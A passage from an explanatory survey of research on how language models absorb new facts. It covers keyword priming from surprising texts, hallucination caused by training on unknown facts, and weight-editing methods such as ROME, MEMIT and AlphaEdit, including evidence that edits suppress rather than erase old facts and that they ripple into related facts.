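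S_prime = average over j of [P_after(k | T_j) / P_before(k | T_j)]

If the probability of "vermilion" after a prompt about sand rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt enters the average as a ratio of 100. The ratio can be just as large for a word the model still almost never produces, such as one whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The researchers therefore also had the model generate text, and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often.

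They tested each text separately, inserting it into ordinary training in place of one of the eight examples in a batch, usually for 20 or 40 batches in a row. They then looked for a property of the text that predicted the amount of priming. Of eight candidates, including the text's length, its readability and the model's overall error on it, the best predictor was the probability the model gave the keyword in its context before training. Texts with a keyword probability below about one in a thousand caused priming, while those above it caused very little. The pattern held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It appeared even after only three presentations of a text, with 20 batches between presentations.

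Priming was much weaker when the test prompts had a different theme from the learned text, so a model that had learned about vermilion seldom gave it as a country or a job. Learning a second text on another theme at the same time made no measurable difference.

One explanation is that a surprising keyword requires more learning. To raise a keyword's probability from 0.1 to 0.9, training has to raise the model's score for it, relative to the other tokens, by about 4.4. Starting from 0.00001, the increase has to be about 13.7, roughly three times as large, and some of that change may carry over to other prompts.

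This explanation is incomplete, because priming doesn't always grow together with memorisation. Sun and colleagues tracked both through the first five updates and found that they rose together in PaLM-2 but not in Llama or Gemma. The link also differed significantly in FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with PaLM-2's architecture, so architecture alone doesn't determine it. The researchers say they don't yet know the mechanism.

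### Two ways to reduce priming

The first remedy is the "stepping-stone" method, in which Gemini rewrites a passage so that related words lead up to the surprising one. For example, one Outlandish text claims that a ripe banana is vermilion. The rewritten version first describes the banana as bright red-orange, then gives vermilion as the more accurate name for that colour. The earlier description makes the keyword "vermilion" less unlikely when the model reaches it.

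Sun and colleagues applied the method to the four texts that had caused the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma-2b and Llama-7b, and the models still learned the original texts. Some of the drop may have occurred because the texts were selected for extreme scores, which often fall on a second measurement. But that can't explain all of it, because priming fell less when the researchers reworded the texts or added sentences about what would follow if the claim were true. The result strengthens the case that low keyword probability causes priming, since the researchers changed that probability while keeping the claim the same. But the priming score tracks only the keyword, so it wouldn't show whether the models had started to describe sand or water as red-orange instead.

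The second remedy is to undo the largest 8% of the weight changes after training on the text and keep the rest. Median priming fell by 96% in PaLM-2, about 70% in Gemma-2b and about 50% in Llama-7b, while memorisation stayed largely intact. In PaLM-2, predictions on Wikipedia text didn't get worse either. The researchers found the method by accident, after seeing that keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both memorisation and priming.

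With both remedies, the model could still produce the keyword after the original text. That test doesn't show that the model could use the fact elsewhere, and a method that suppresses unwanted spread might also suppress useful generalisation.

### How long conflicting facts last

The team's earlier study of memory, *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024), used a first version of Outlandish with five elaborate falsehoods, such as the claim that clouds are sheep grazing in the sky. Each falsehood had several unusual keywords and 200 phrasings. The researchers also wrote a mundane version that used the keywords in more reasonable ways and a jumbled version with the words out of order.

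They inserted these texts while fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model on other material, then continued the fine-tuning without them. The model still predicted many of the falsehoods' keywords 10,000 training steps later, but it forgot the mundane and jumbled versions much sooner. Some keywords lasted that long even when the model had seen the falsehood only ten times. Sun and colleagues concluded that the facts that were easiest to insert and lasted longest were between complete consistency with world knowledge and complete randomness.

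Five facts are a small basis for that conclusion, and at least one of the versions meant to be mundane is strange, since it says sponges contribute to the health of the "marine multiverse". Keyword prediction also measures only whether the model can continue the inserted text, which it could do even if it stored that text separately from its other knowledge.

The researchers found that training on a falsehood changed the model's weights in a direction almost perpendicular to the changes from the main fine-tuning task. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.003, compared with 0.88 between two rounds of training on the same falsehood. This may help explain why the later training didn't overwrite the falsehood. But unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the measurement doesn't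 explain why the falsehoods outlasted the mundane texts.

The two Outlandish studies also differ on where such a memory is stored. In the 2024 study, removing the largest 20% of the changes made by training on a falsehood erased it completely. In the 2025 study, the memory mostly survived the removal of the largest 8%. The studies used different models and removed different amounts, so both results may be right, but together they don't establish which changes store the fact.

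### New facts and hallucination

Developers usually fine-tune a model on many facts at once, and the main worry then is hallucination, in which the model makes a plausible but false statement. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models hallucinated more as they learned the unknown facts in their training data, and that hallucination increased with the number of unknown facts.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study. They taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. In some runs, they replaced all the fine-tuning questions of one type, such as those about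 subjects of study, with questions about people the model had not been trained on.

This replacement cut the model's accuracy on the same type of question by more than half, even though the test covered only people it had already learned about. Accuracy also fell on other types of question and on real-world questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The share of new facts within a type mattered more than their share of the whole training set. Even a small number of new facts lowered accuracy sharply if training included no known facts of that type. When known facts of the same type stayed in the mix, accuracy fell slowly until new facts made up most of the mix.

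Dang and colleagues traced the errors to attention. After training on unknown facts, the model's attention heads gave less weight to the person's name and more to the surrounding words of the question as the model began its answer. Plausibly, this is because the model has nothing to retrieve for an unknown name, so it learns to reduce its training error by relying on the question's wording and on typical answers, and then does the same for people it knows.

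Dang and colleagues tested whether changes in attention caused the errors by adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention blocks close to their values before training. Hallucination fell substantially, both on the affected type of question and on the Wikidata questions. But on the Wikidata questions, the attention weight on the key name fell further than it had without the penalty. They explain that the penalty also blocks the increase in attention to names that training on known facts normally brings. Still, errors fell even though attention to names fell too, so the result supports a role for attention in general more than the specific claim about names.

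A method called KnownPatch improved results by training on unknown facts first and known ones last. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. The same mixture in random order did worse. KnownPatch also helped with types of fact that the final stage left out, so it didn't work simply by rehearsing them.

The damage spread mainly through shared wording. When the researchers trained a model on one reasoning task with unknown facts, its accuracy fell by 25.6% on that task and by 16.6% on variants with similar wording but a different meaning. It fell by only 6.7% on variants with the same meaning but different wording. Shared wording may also help explain why "vermilion" spread to questions about colour, since those test prompts had words in common with the training text. But the Outlandish experiments didn't separate the effect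 of wording from that of theme.

### Do the studies measure the same thing?

Each study defined fit differently and measured a different outcome, so the results can seem contradictory. Models appear to most easily learn facts that fit what they already know, yet surprising facts have a larger effect on them.

| Study | What counts as fitting | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ou and colleagues | The subject is a real celebrity | Recall of the trained facts |
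| Mehri and Schütze | The new relation follows an old one that a linear probe can read | Correct answers for untrained subjects |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | The keyword was predictable in its context | Spread of the keyword to other prompts |
| Sun and colleagues, 2024 | The text agrees with common knowledge | Recall of keywords after further training |
| Dang and colleagues | The model had already learned the fact | Errors about other people and things it knew |

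In theory, a model can learn a fact slowly and the fact can still have a large effect on it, as the penguin did in McClelland's simulations. The 2024 finding that conflicting facts were the easiest to insert is harder to reconcile with slow learning. A model may memorise a strange sentence quickly and keep it for a long time, but store it in isolation, which would make it hard to integrate with what the model already knows.

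The results on generalisation and priming may also reflect similar behaviour. In both cases the model carries a new word from its training context to a related one. Extending "crab" from Paris to Munich is correct only because the experimenters chose a rule that allows it, and no such rule exists for extending "vermilion" from joy to sand, so that counts as an error.

The 10⁻³ threshold doesn't transfer to ordinary fine-tuning data. The people in Dang and colleagues' experiment had ordinary attributes, with 50 possible subjects of study and 181 possible birth years. A model that knew the format and guessed evenly would give the right subject a probability of 2% and the right year about 0.6%, both well above the 0.1% threshold. Training on these facts still caused many errors. The results probably differ because each Outlandish text raised the probability of one particular word, while training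 on a thousand unknown people made the model rely less on names.

None of these experiments varied fit and predictability independently. A useful test would teach a model a fact that it couldn't have predicted but that fits a familiar pattern, like the fact that the trout is a fish. The simulations predict that the model would learn such a fact quickly and with little interference, but the Outlandish threshold predicts strong priming if the keyword's probability is low enough.

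## How is a fact edited directly in the weights, and is the old fact overwritten?

Knowledge editing starts from a theory of where the model looks up a fact, and changes the weights there. Three well-known methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, share the same account of how models recall facts and use much of the same algebra. All three can make a model give a new answer most of the time, but recent experiments suggest that the old answer often remains in the model after the edit.

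### How a transformer recalls a fact

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that a feed-forward block works rather like a lookup table. The block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to certain patterns in the text. The matching column of the second matrix is a value, which the block adds to its output in proportion to the key's response. Many keys respond at once, so the output is a mixture of values.

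Meng and colleagues adapted this idea for ROME. They treat the whole list of numbers between the two matrices as one key, *k*, and the output of the second matrix, *W*, as its value, so that *v* = *Wk*. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", the key identifies the tower, and the value holds what the block contributes about it. In a model that processes text from left to right, this key can't depend on later words. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower was built by" therefore produce the same key, so an edit meant to change the tower's city also changes the block's output when the prompt is about its builder.

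Geva, Bastings and colleagues described the rest of the process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). By blocking attention between chosen positions, they separated recall into enrichment and extraction. In enrichment, the early feed-forward blocks add many attributes to the representation at the subject's last token, which for the Eiffel Tower might include Paris, France and iron. In extraction, information about the relation moves to the last token of the prompt, where attention heads in later layers retrieve the attribute that fits the question. ROME changes the enrichment but not the extraction mechanism.

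### The ROME update

To change the model's location for the tower to Rome, the editor needs the tower's key, k∗, and a new value, v∗. It reads the key from the model and finds the value by gradient descent, adjusting the block's output at the tower's name until the model completes the prompt with "Rome". The weights stay fixed during this search.

The search fits the value to particular prompts, so the value may work poorly in other contexts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited models that fill in blanked-out tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Values optimised with the whole answer blank worked for one-token answers but failed more often as answers got longer, because the model had to continue from partly filled answers that the search had not covered. Including such answers in the search recovered much of the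 lost performance.

The remaining step is to change *W* so that it maps k∗ to v∗ and disturbs other keys as little as possible. Put the existing keys in the columns of a matrix *K* and their values in *V*. ROME minimises

‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk∗ = v∗

where Ŵ is the edited matrix. Let C = KKᵀ, which records how strongly, and in which combinations, the entries of the keys are active. Nobody has the full list of keys, so ROME estimates *C* from a sample of ordinary text.

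The derivation assumes that the original *W* already fits the old pairs as well as a matrix can, which means that WC = VKᵀ. With the constraint added, a Lagrange multiplier λ (here a column of numbers) gives

ŴC = VKᵀ + λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = λk∗ᵀ, so Ŵ = W + λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Substituting this into Ŵk∗ = v∗ fixes λ, and the result is

Ŵ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

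The same formula shows what happens to every other key. Multiplying the update by some other key *k* gives

Ŵk − Wk = (v∗ − Wk∗) · (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

so *k* receives the change intended for the tower, multiplied by the fraction on the right. That share is zero only if k∗ᵀC⁻¹k is zero.

Suppose that keys have two entries, that *C* is the identity matrix, and that the tower's key is (1, 0). A key of (0.6, 0.8), perhaps for another Paris landmark, then receives 60% of the push towards Rome. Later layers may outweigh this push, so 60% is not the probability that the landmark moves to Rome. Real keys also have many more entries (16,384 in GPT-J), which leaves far more room for them to point in different directions.

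The matrix *C* reduces the leak for keys that are common in the sample. If the key (0.6, 0.8) occurs often enough to make *C* = I + 9kkᵀ, its share falls from 60% to about 9%. But the share for the key (0, 1) goes from 0 to −64%, a push in the opposite direction.

### Many edits and protected keys

ROME edits one fact by changing one matrix. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2023), Meng, Sharma and colleagues extended it to thousands of facts with MEMIT, which spreads the edits over several neighbouring layers. MEMIT first finds the representation that each subject should have after the last of these layers. With five layers, it changes the first to close a fifth of the gap between the current representation and this target, measures the remaining gap, changes the second layer to close a quarter of that, and so on. If every step works perfectly, each layer supplies an equal part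 of the change.

MEMIT also replaces ROME's strict condition with a compromise. For keys K₁ and new values V₁, it adds to a layer the matrix

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

which minimises the combined error on old and new pairs, with a constant inside *C* that sets how much the old pairs count. In the two-entry example with C = I, one such update would give the tower's key half of the intended change and the landmark's key 30%. Giving the old pairs less weight brings the edit closer to its target and increases the leak.

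*AlphaEdit* (2024) protects old keys more strictly. It identifies the directions that the protected keys hardly use, their null space, and projects the update onto them. To protect a single key *k* of length 1, the projection is P = I − kkᵀ. Leaving out the terms that the full method uses to limit the size of the update and preserve earlier edits, the change to *W* becomes

(v∗ − Wk∗)(Pk∗)ᵀ / (k∗ᵀPk∗)

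With (0.6, 0.8) protected, Pk∗ is (0.64, −0.48) and the denominator is 0.64. The protected key's share is (0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8) / 0.64, which is zero. The unprotected key (0, 1) now has a share of −0.48 / 0.64, or −75%.

| Key | ROME, C = I | ROME, (0.6, 0.8) common in the text | AlphaEdit, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 9% | 0% |
| (0, 1) | 0% | −64% | −75% |

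In this example, ROME's update approaches AlphaEdit's as the second key becomes more common. Protecting the second key also requires a larger update, because the edit can use only the part of the tower's key that lies outside the protected direction. If the two keys pointed the same way, no update could change the output for one without changing it for the other.

### Where the fact is and where to edit it

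Meng and colleagues used activation patching to choose which layers to edit. On average, it pointed to early and middle feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether this works for individual facts. They used CounterFact, a dataset that pairs true statements with false replacements, and selected 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs around a layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

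The correlation between the patching result and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but ROME could still change them at layer 6.

ROME's success rate averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for patching to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used scores for paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL, or a second dataset. They also tried tasks that should depend more on where a fact is stored, such as erasing or strengthening it. Across these tasks and four editing methods, patching explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

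Later work has mostly accepted this result. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the doubt from single facts to broader behaviours. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those identified by patching but didn't exactly match them, so they chose layers by testing edits directly. Patching was a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer. In both of their main diffusion models, edits worked best at the subject's last token, as the older account predicts, and much worse after the subject. Hase and colleagues likewise credit patching with revealing the importance of that token.

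They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. If so, a successful edit doesn't have to replace the old fact. ROME changes one matrix and leaves every other weight unchanged, so any part of the fact stored elsewhere is still there.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether they could bring the old answers back. They used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the size of the edited matrix, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained it to make the old answer more probable than the new one while removing few weights and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the original. A single mask had to work for every edit, so it couldn't just undo one fact's update.

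For ROME, they trained the mask on 3,000 separate CounterFact edits from ten relations and tested it on 1,700 others from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained the mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on 1,000 different edits. Before masking, the edited models rarely preferred the old answer. The highest rate was 7.2%, for GPT-2 XL with MEMIT edits. The table gives the results on the test edits.

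| Method and model | Share of the layer's weights removed | Old answer again more probable than the new | Same top answer as the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

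On ten relations that the mask had not been trained on, it still reversed 77% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2. This would be unlikely if the mask had only learned common answers to ten types of question. Nor did it work by removing the largest changes, since the average change at the masked positions in GPT-2 XL was about a tenth of the average over the whole matrix. The mask also partly repaired the damage ROME edits did to GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which had risen from 17.8 to 44.5 after the edits and fell to 25.7 with the mask.

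To find out how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each block raised the score of the old or new answer. In GPT-2 XL, the edited feed-forward block contributed about 35 times as much to the new answer as it had to the old one in the original model. Attention blocks in later layers then contributed far more than usual, while later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention. The researchers concluded that the edit causes too much attention to the subject, which suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

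This agrees with the account of extraction, in which later attention copies information from the subject's name to the answer. It could also explain "loud facts" such as the relocated Louvre, where just mentioning the Louvre changed unrelated answers. But a larger contribution from an attention block doesn't prove that its heads attend more to the subject, since they might instead be copying a much stronger signal.

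In another experiment, Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while ROME made its edits, and success fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, which is too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. They also compared the mask only with no mask, so they can't rule out that removing an equal number of random weights would hinder ROME too.

The evidence that old facts survive editing is stronger than the evidence for the mechanism. The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't supply thousands of different old answers, and most of them must come from the rest of the model. But an edit counts as reversed if the model only ranks the old answer above the new one. GPT-2 XL originally gave the right answers an average probability of only 4.5%, so some of this knowledge was already weak before editing. Holmov and colleagues didn't test AlphaEdit.

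An edit may suppress the old fact and still add some of the new one to the model, as the Italy features in Friedman and Song's edited model suggest. That may not be enough to change the model's answers to related questions.

### When the model can choose the old answer

An edited model may also give the new answer when it writes freely but prefer the old one when it is shown both. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this surface compliance in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They tested for it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 1,000 questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. Their edits corrected the model's mistakes. For example, the model had named someone called Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit replaced him with John Russell Hind.

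Besides AlphaEdit, the study tested RLEdit, which learns to produce edits through reinforcement learning, and UltraEdit, which is designed for very large numbers of edits. The usual test supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer as the model writes, and with that help all three methods produced the new answer in 90% to 96% of cases. Without it, the rates fell to 78.0% for AlphaEdit, 72.5% for RLEdit and 58.5% for UltraEdit, compared with 18.1% for the unedited model.

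Gu and colleagues then asked the model to choose between its old answer and the new one, in some versions with "uncertain" as a third option. The model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time after AlphaEdit, 41.9% after RLEdit and 37.3% after UltraEdit, compared with 33.7% without editing. Elsewhere, Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit and UltraEdit did worse than no editing, but in both reports the two editors had little effect on the model's choices.

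After editing with RLEdit and UltraEdit, the model therefore still recognised the old answers and preferred them. For AlphaEdit, the test shows mainly that the model still gives the new answer when the question format changes. AlphaEdit may have changed the stored fact or suppressed the old answer more thoroughly, and a multiple-choice question can't distinguish between the two.

Gu and colleagues also added a passage, written from memory by the unedited model, that supported the old answer. The AlphaEdit model then chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model given the same kind of passage. An irrelevant passage lowered the AlphaEdit model's rate only to 69.4%. This sensitivity fits the idea that the old answer is suppressed, since a hint might be enough to bring it back. However, the passage itself contains the old answer, so the model may have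 taken the answer from there.

Gu and colleagues also edited the same questions three times, first with the correct answers, then with false ones, then with the correct ones again. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the most recently inserted answer in 79.4% of cases after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. Restoring the correct answers therefore worked less well than inserting them the first time. In contrast, the older networks that showed savings relearned lost material quickly. The researchers attribute the drop to conflicts left by earlier edits. But each round also adds 1,000 edits, and AlphaEdit increasingly harmed the model's general abilities as edits accumulated, so the number of edits alone may explain some of the decline.

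### Fine-tuning after an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured how many edits survive this fine-tuning in 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data came from commonsense questions or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and was not chosen to relate to the edits. Some runs trained all the weights, while others used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them, or its variant DoRA.

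Later training usually made edits less effective, but by widely varying amounts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on ZsRE questions, Llama 2 gave the new answer 93.2% of the time. LoRA training reduced this to 50.5%, and training all the weights reduced it to 24.4%. In GPT-J, training all the weights after the same number of AlphaEdit edits reduced success only from 99.3% to 99.0%.

AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35.4 percentage points and MEMIT's by 9.7. Cheng and colleagues suspect that AlphaEdit's null space is the cause, because ordinary text hardly uses the directions in it, so later training can change them freely. But a plain gradient step changes a matrix only along the keys of the training text, so directions that the text doesn't use should change little. The edit could also fail because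 other layers change, so that the edited layer receives a different key or its output has a different effect.

Their own results support this second possibility. They edited Llama 2 with AlphaEdit on CounterFact, then fine-tuned it without changing the edited layers. Fine-tuning reduced the share of edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 60.3% with 1,000 edits. The edited weights hadn't changed, so fine-tuning had suppressed the edit much as the edit may have suppressed the original fact.

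Cheng and colleagues also claim that tuning only some layers removes more edits than tuning all of them, but they may have used the wrong figures. They give success rates of 98% and 90.6% for full-layer tuning of Llama 2, whereas their main results list these figures for GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The main results for full-layer tuning of Llama 2 are 61% and 56.9%, lower than the 66% and 57.8% after tuning only the edited layers, so the claim doesn't hold if these are the right figures.

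In the examples Cheng and colleagues examined, when fine-tuning removed an edit, the old fact didn't always return. One edit had changed a television programme's origin from India to Poland, and after fine-tuning the model answered "India" again. Another had changed where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London".

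## What happens to related facts after an edit?

Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can fail in two ways that questions about the tower's city don't reveal. The edit may fail to update facts that depend on it, such as the tower's country, or it may change facts it shouldn't affect, such as the Louvre's city. Both failures are common, and an editing method that does better on one can do worse on the other.

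### Six questions about one edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests facts up to two steps away from the edited one. In one example, an edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
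| Logical generalisation | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession now counts |
| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded it |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe, because this is Prince's full name |
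| Preservation | Who is Prince's other sibling? | Still Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same person as before |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add real facts and 2,000 that insert false ones. Half of the false ones are about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues used it to test ROME, MEMIT and MEND, an older method that trains a second network to produce edits. They counted only successful edits and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

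Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. The alias tests raised the average, because the models passed at least 86.8% of them in every setting. The models did much worse on logical generalisation, especially for popular subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on a popular subject, so an edit has to change more of them.

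Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures on related questions after ROME edits in each of three models. Isolated storage would have left the original answers in place, but the models gave them in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. In 31% to 45%, they generated something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in the rest they gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. The edits had mostly disturbed the related knowledge without updating it. However, the sample may include questions whose answers should not have changed. If so, the share of original answers would be higher among the other questions, because giving the original answer can only be a failure when the answer should have changed.

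### A chain of two facts

An edit to the citizenship of the American baseball player Eddie Mathews shows what the compositional tests require. Before the edit, the model can connect two facts:

Eddie Mathews → citizenship → United States → capital → Washington, D.C.

The edit changes Mathews's citizenship to the United Kingdom but doesn't change any country's capital, so the model should answer "London" when asked for the capital of the country he was a citizen of. The question never mentions the United Kingdom, which is the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second.

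*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from such chains. One part contains 1,000 cases each of two, three and four steps, with three wordings per case, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). Another part uses facts that changed in the real world. When Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J to reflect these changes, every method except fine-tuning was almost perfect on the edited facts. But the edited models did much worse on the multi-step questions than the original model.

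The edited models scored substantially higher when they wrote out the intermediate steps than when they had to combine the facts internally. Once a model has written "United Kingdom", it only has to answer an ordinary question about a single fact.

### Why an edit can miss the second step

In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answer two-step questions, such as one asking for the capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of. Early layers identify the country, called the bridge entity, at the end of the phrase that describes it. Middle layers carry the country and the relation "capital" to the last token of the prompt, where later layers find the answer.

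They checked this account with activation patching. For example, in a prompt about the currency of the Eiffel Tower's country, they replaced the representation of France at the last token with that of China, expecting the model to answer "renminbi". This kind of replacement worked in 85% of cases in Llama and 97% in Qwen. Replacing the relation worked in only about 56% and 55%, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

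If the account is right, an edit's success depends on which step it changes. ROME edits an early layer, and the edit takes effect at the subject's name. Suppose ROME is used to give the United States a new capital. A question about the capital of Mathews's country doesn't mention the United States, and by the time the model has worked out which country is meant, the edited layer has already run, so later layers supply the old capital. WISE has the opposite problem. It adds weights in a late layer, which the model may reach only after finishing the first step. In tests by Yao and colleagues, ROME did worse on edits to the second step and WISE did worse on edits to the first.

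This can't be the whole explanation, because the Mathews edit changes the first step and his name is in the question, so an early-layer edit should work. Yet the model answered "Moscow" after a MEMIT edit and "Birmingham" after an AlphaEdit edit. In both cases, the signal for the bridge entity was weak at the last token. An edit may therefore act in the right place but be too weak there to support the next step.

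Their remedy, CaKE, fine-tunes the model on small artificial tasks that require it to use the new fact. Suppose the new fact is that someone is a citizen of Japan. In one task, three people wear different colours, and the model must give the citizenship of the person in green, who is the person the new fact is about. In another, Japan appears on page 6 of an imaginary book, and the model must say which page the person's country is on. The table gives accuracy on MQuAKE questions for Llama 3 8B. "LoRA" in the table means fine-tuning on the new facts alone.

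| Method | Single steps, false facts | Multi-step questions, false facts | Multi-step questions, real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| LoRA | 66.0% | 27.6% | 66.0% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% | 81.4% |

Practice using a fact appears to help the model connect it to other knowledge. But CaKE also gives the model more text, and more varied text, than plain LoRA, so the task design may not account for the whole gain. Model size also matters. In Llama 3 70B, plain LoRA reached 53.2% on the multi-step questions about false facts, compared with 65.4% for CaKE.

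### Editing the neighbours too

Another approach is to work out the consequences of an edit explicitly instead of leaving them to the model. In *ChainEdit* (2025), Dong, Shen and colleagues use logical rules to determine which other facts should change. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues also plan all the changes together, so that they interfere less with one another and with facts that should stay the same.

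On average, five existing editors tested on GPT-J updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but they also turned 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same from right to wrong. AlphaEdit updated more related facts than ROME or MEMIT, but it also damaged more of the facts that should have stayed the same (71.2%). It protects directions common in a general sample of text, which may miss the facts closest to a particular edit.

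Facts that should stay the same were damaged more when their keys were closer to the edited fact's key. Edits propagated better to facts that should change when the keys were moderately close, but very close keys could make propagation worse when the facts needed different answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations in naturally occurring facts.

Their method first lists related facts that should change and others that should not. For the edited fact and each fact *i* that should change with it, the method then chooses a new value vᵢ, the output that the edited matrix *W* should give for the fact's key kᵢ. It does so by minimising

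Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ)‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when each value produces the intended answer oᵢ. The middle sum keeps each value close to the current output, and does so more strictly when dᵢ is large, meaning that the fact's key resembles the key of a fact that must not change. The last sum penalizes very different values for facts with similar keys, because sᵢⱼ grows as two keys get closer. A single matrix can map nearly identical keys to very different values only if its weights change a great deal. The constants α and β weight the last two sums.

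Before changing any weights, the method checks whether the planned values produce the right answers, and it rejects the edit if too many don't. With 839 requested edits in Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation and 72.4% on relation specificity, compared with 63.1% and 58.7% for the best competing method. However, its success rate on the edited facts themselves was slightly lower, at 96.2% compared with 99.2% for AlphaEdit. When the method accepted every edit, logical generalisation fell to 66.4% and relation specificity to 66.5%, still above the competing methods.

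The rival methods received the same related facts, so the comparison between editors is fair. But these scores are weak evidence of how well a model absorbs a new fact, because the editor supplies many of the consequences as further edits.

### How one edit can break a larger structure

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied the damage edits do to facts that should stay the same. They built an artificial world in which they knew every fact. It has 2,048 entities arranged in three rings, each containing all the entities in a separate random order. In each ring, every entity has a relation to each neighbour one to four steps away in either direction, which makes eight relations per ring and 24 in all. The relations within a ring depend on one another, since moving two steps is the same as moving one step twice.

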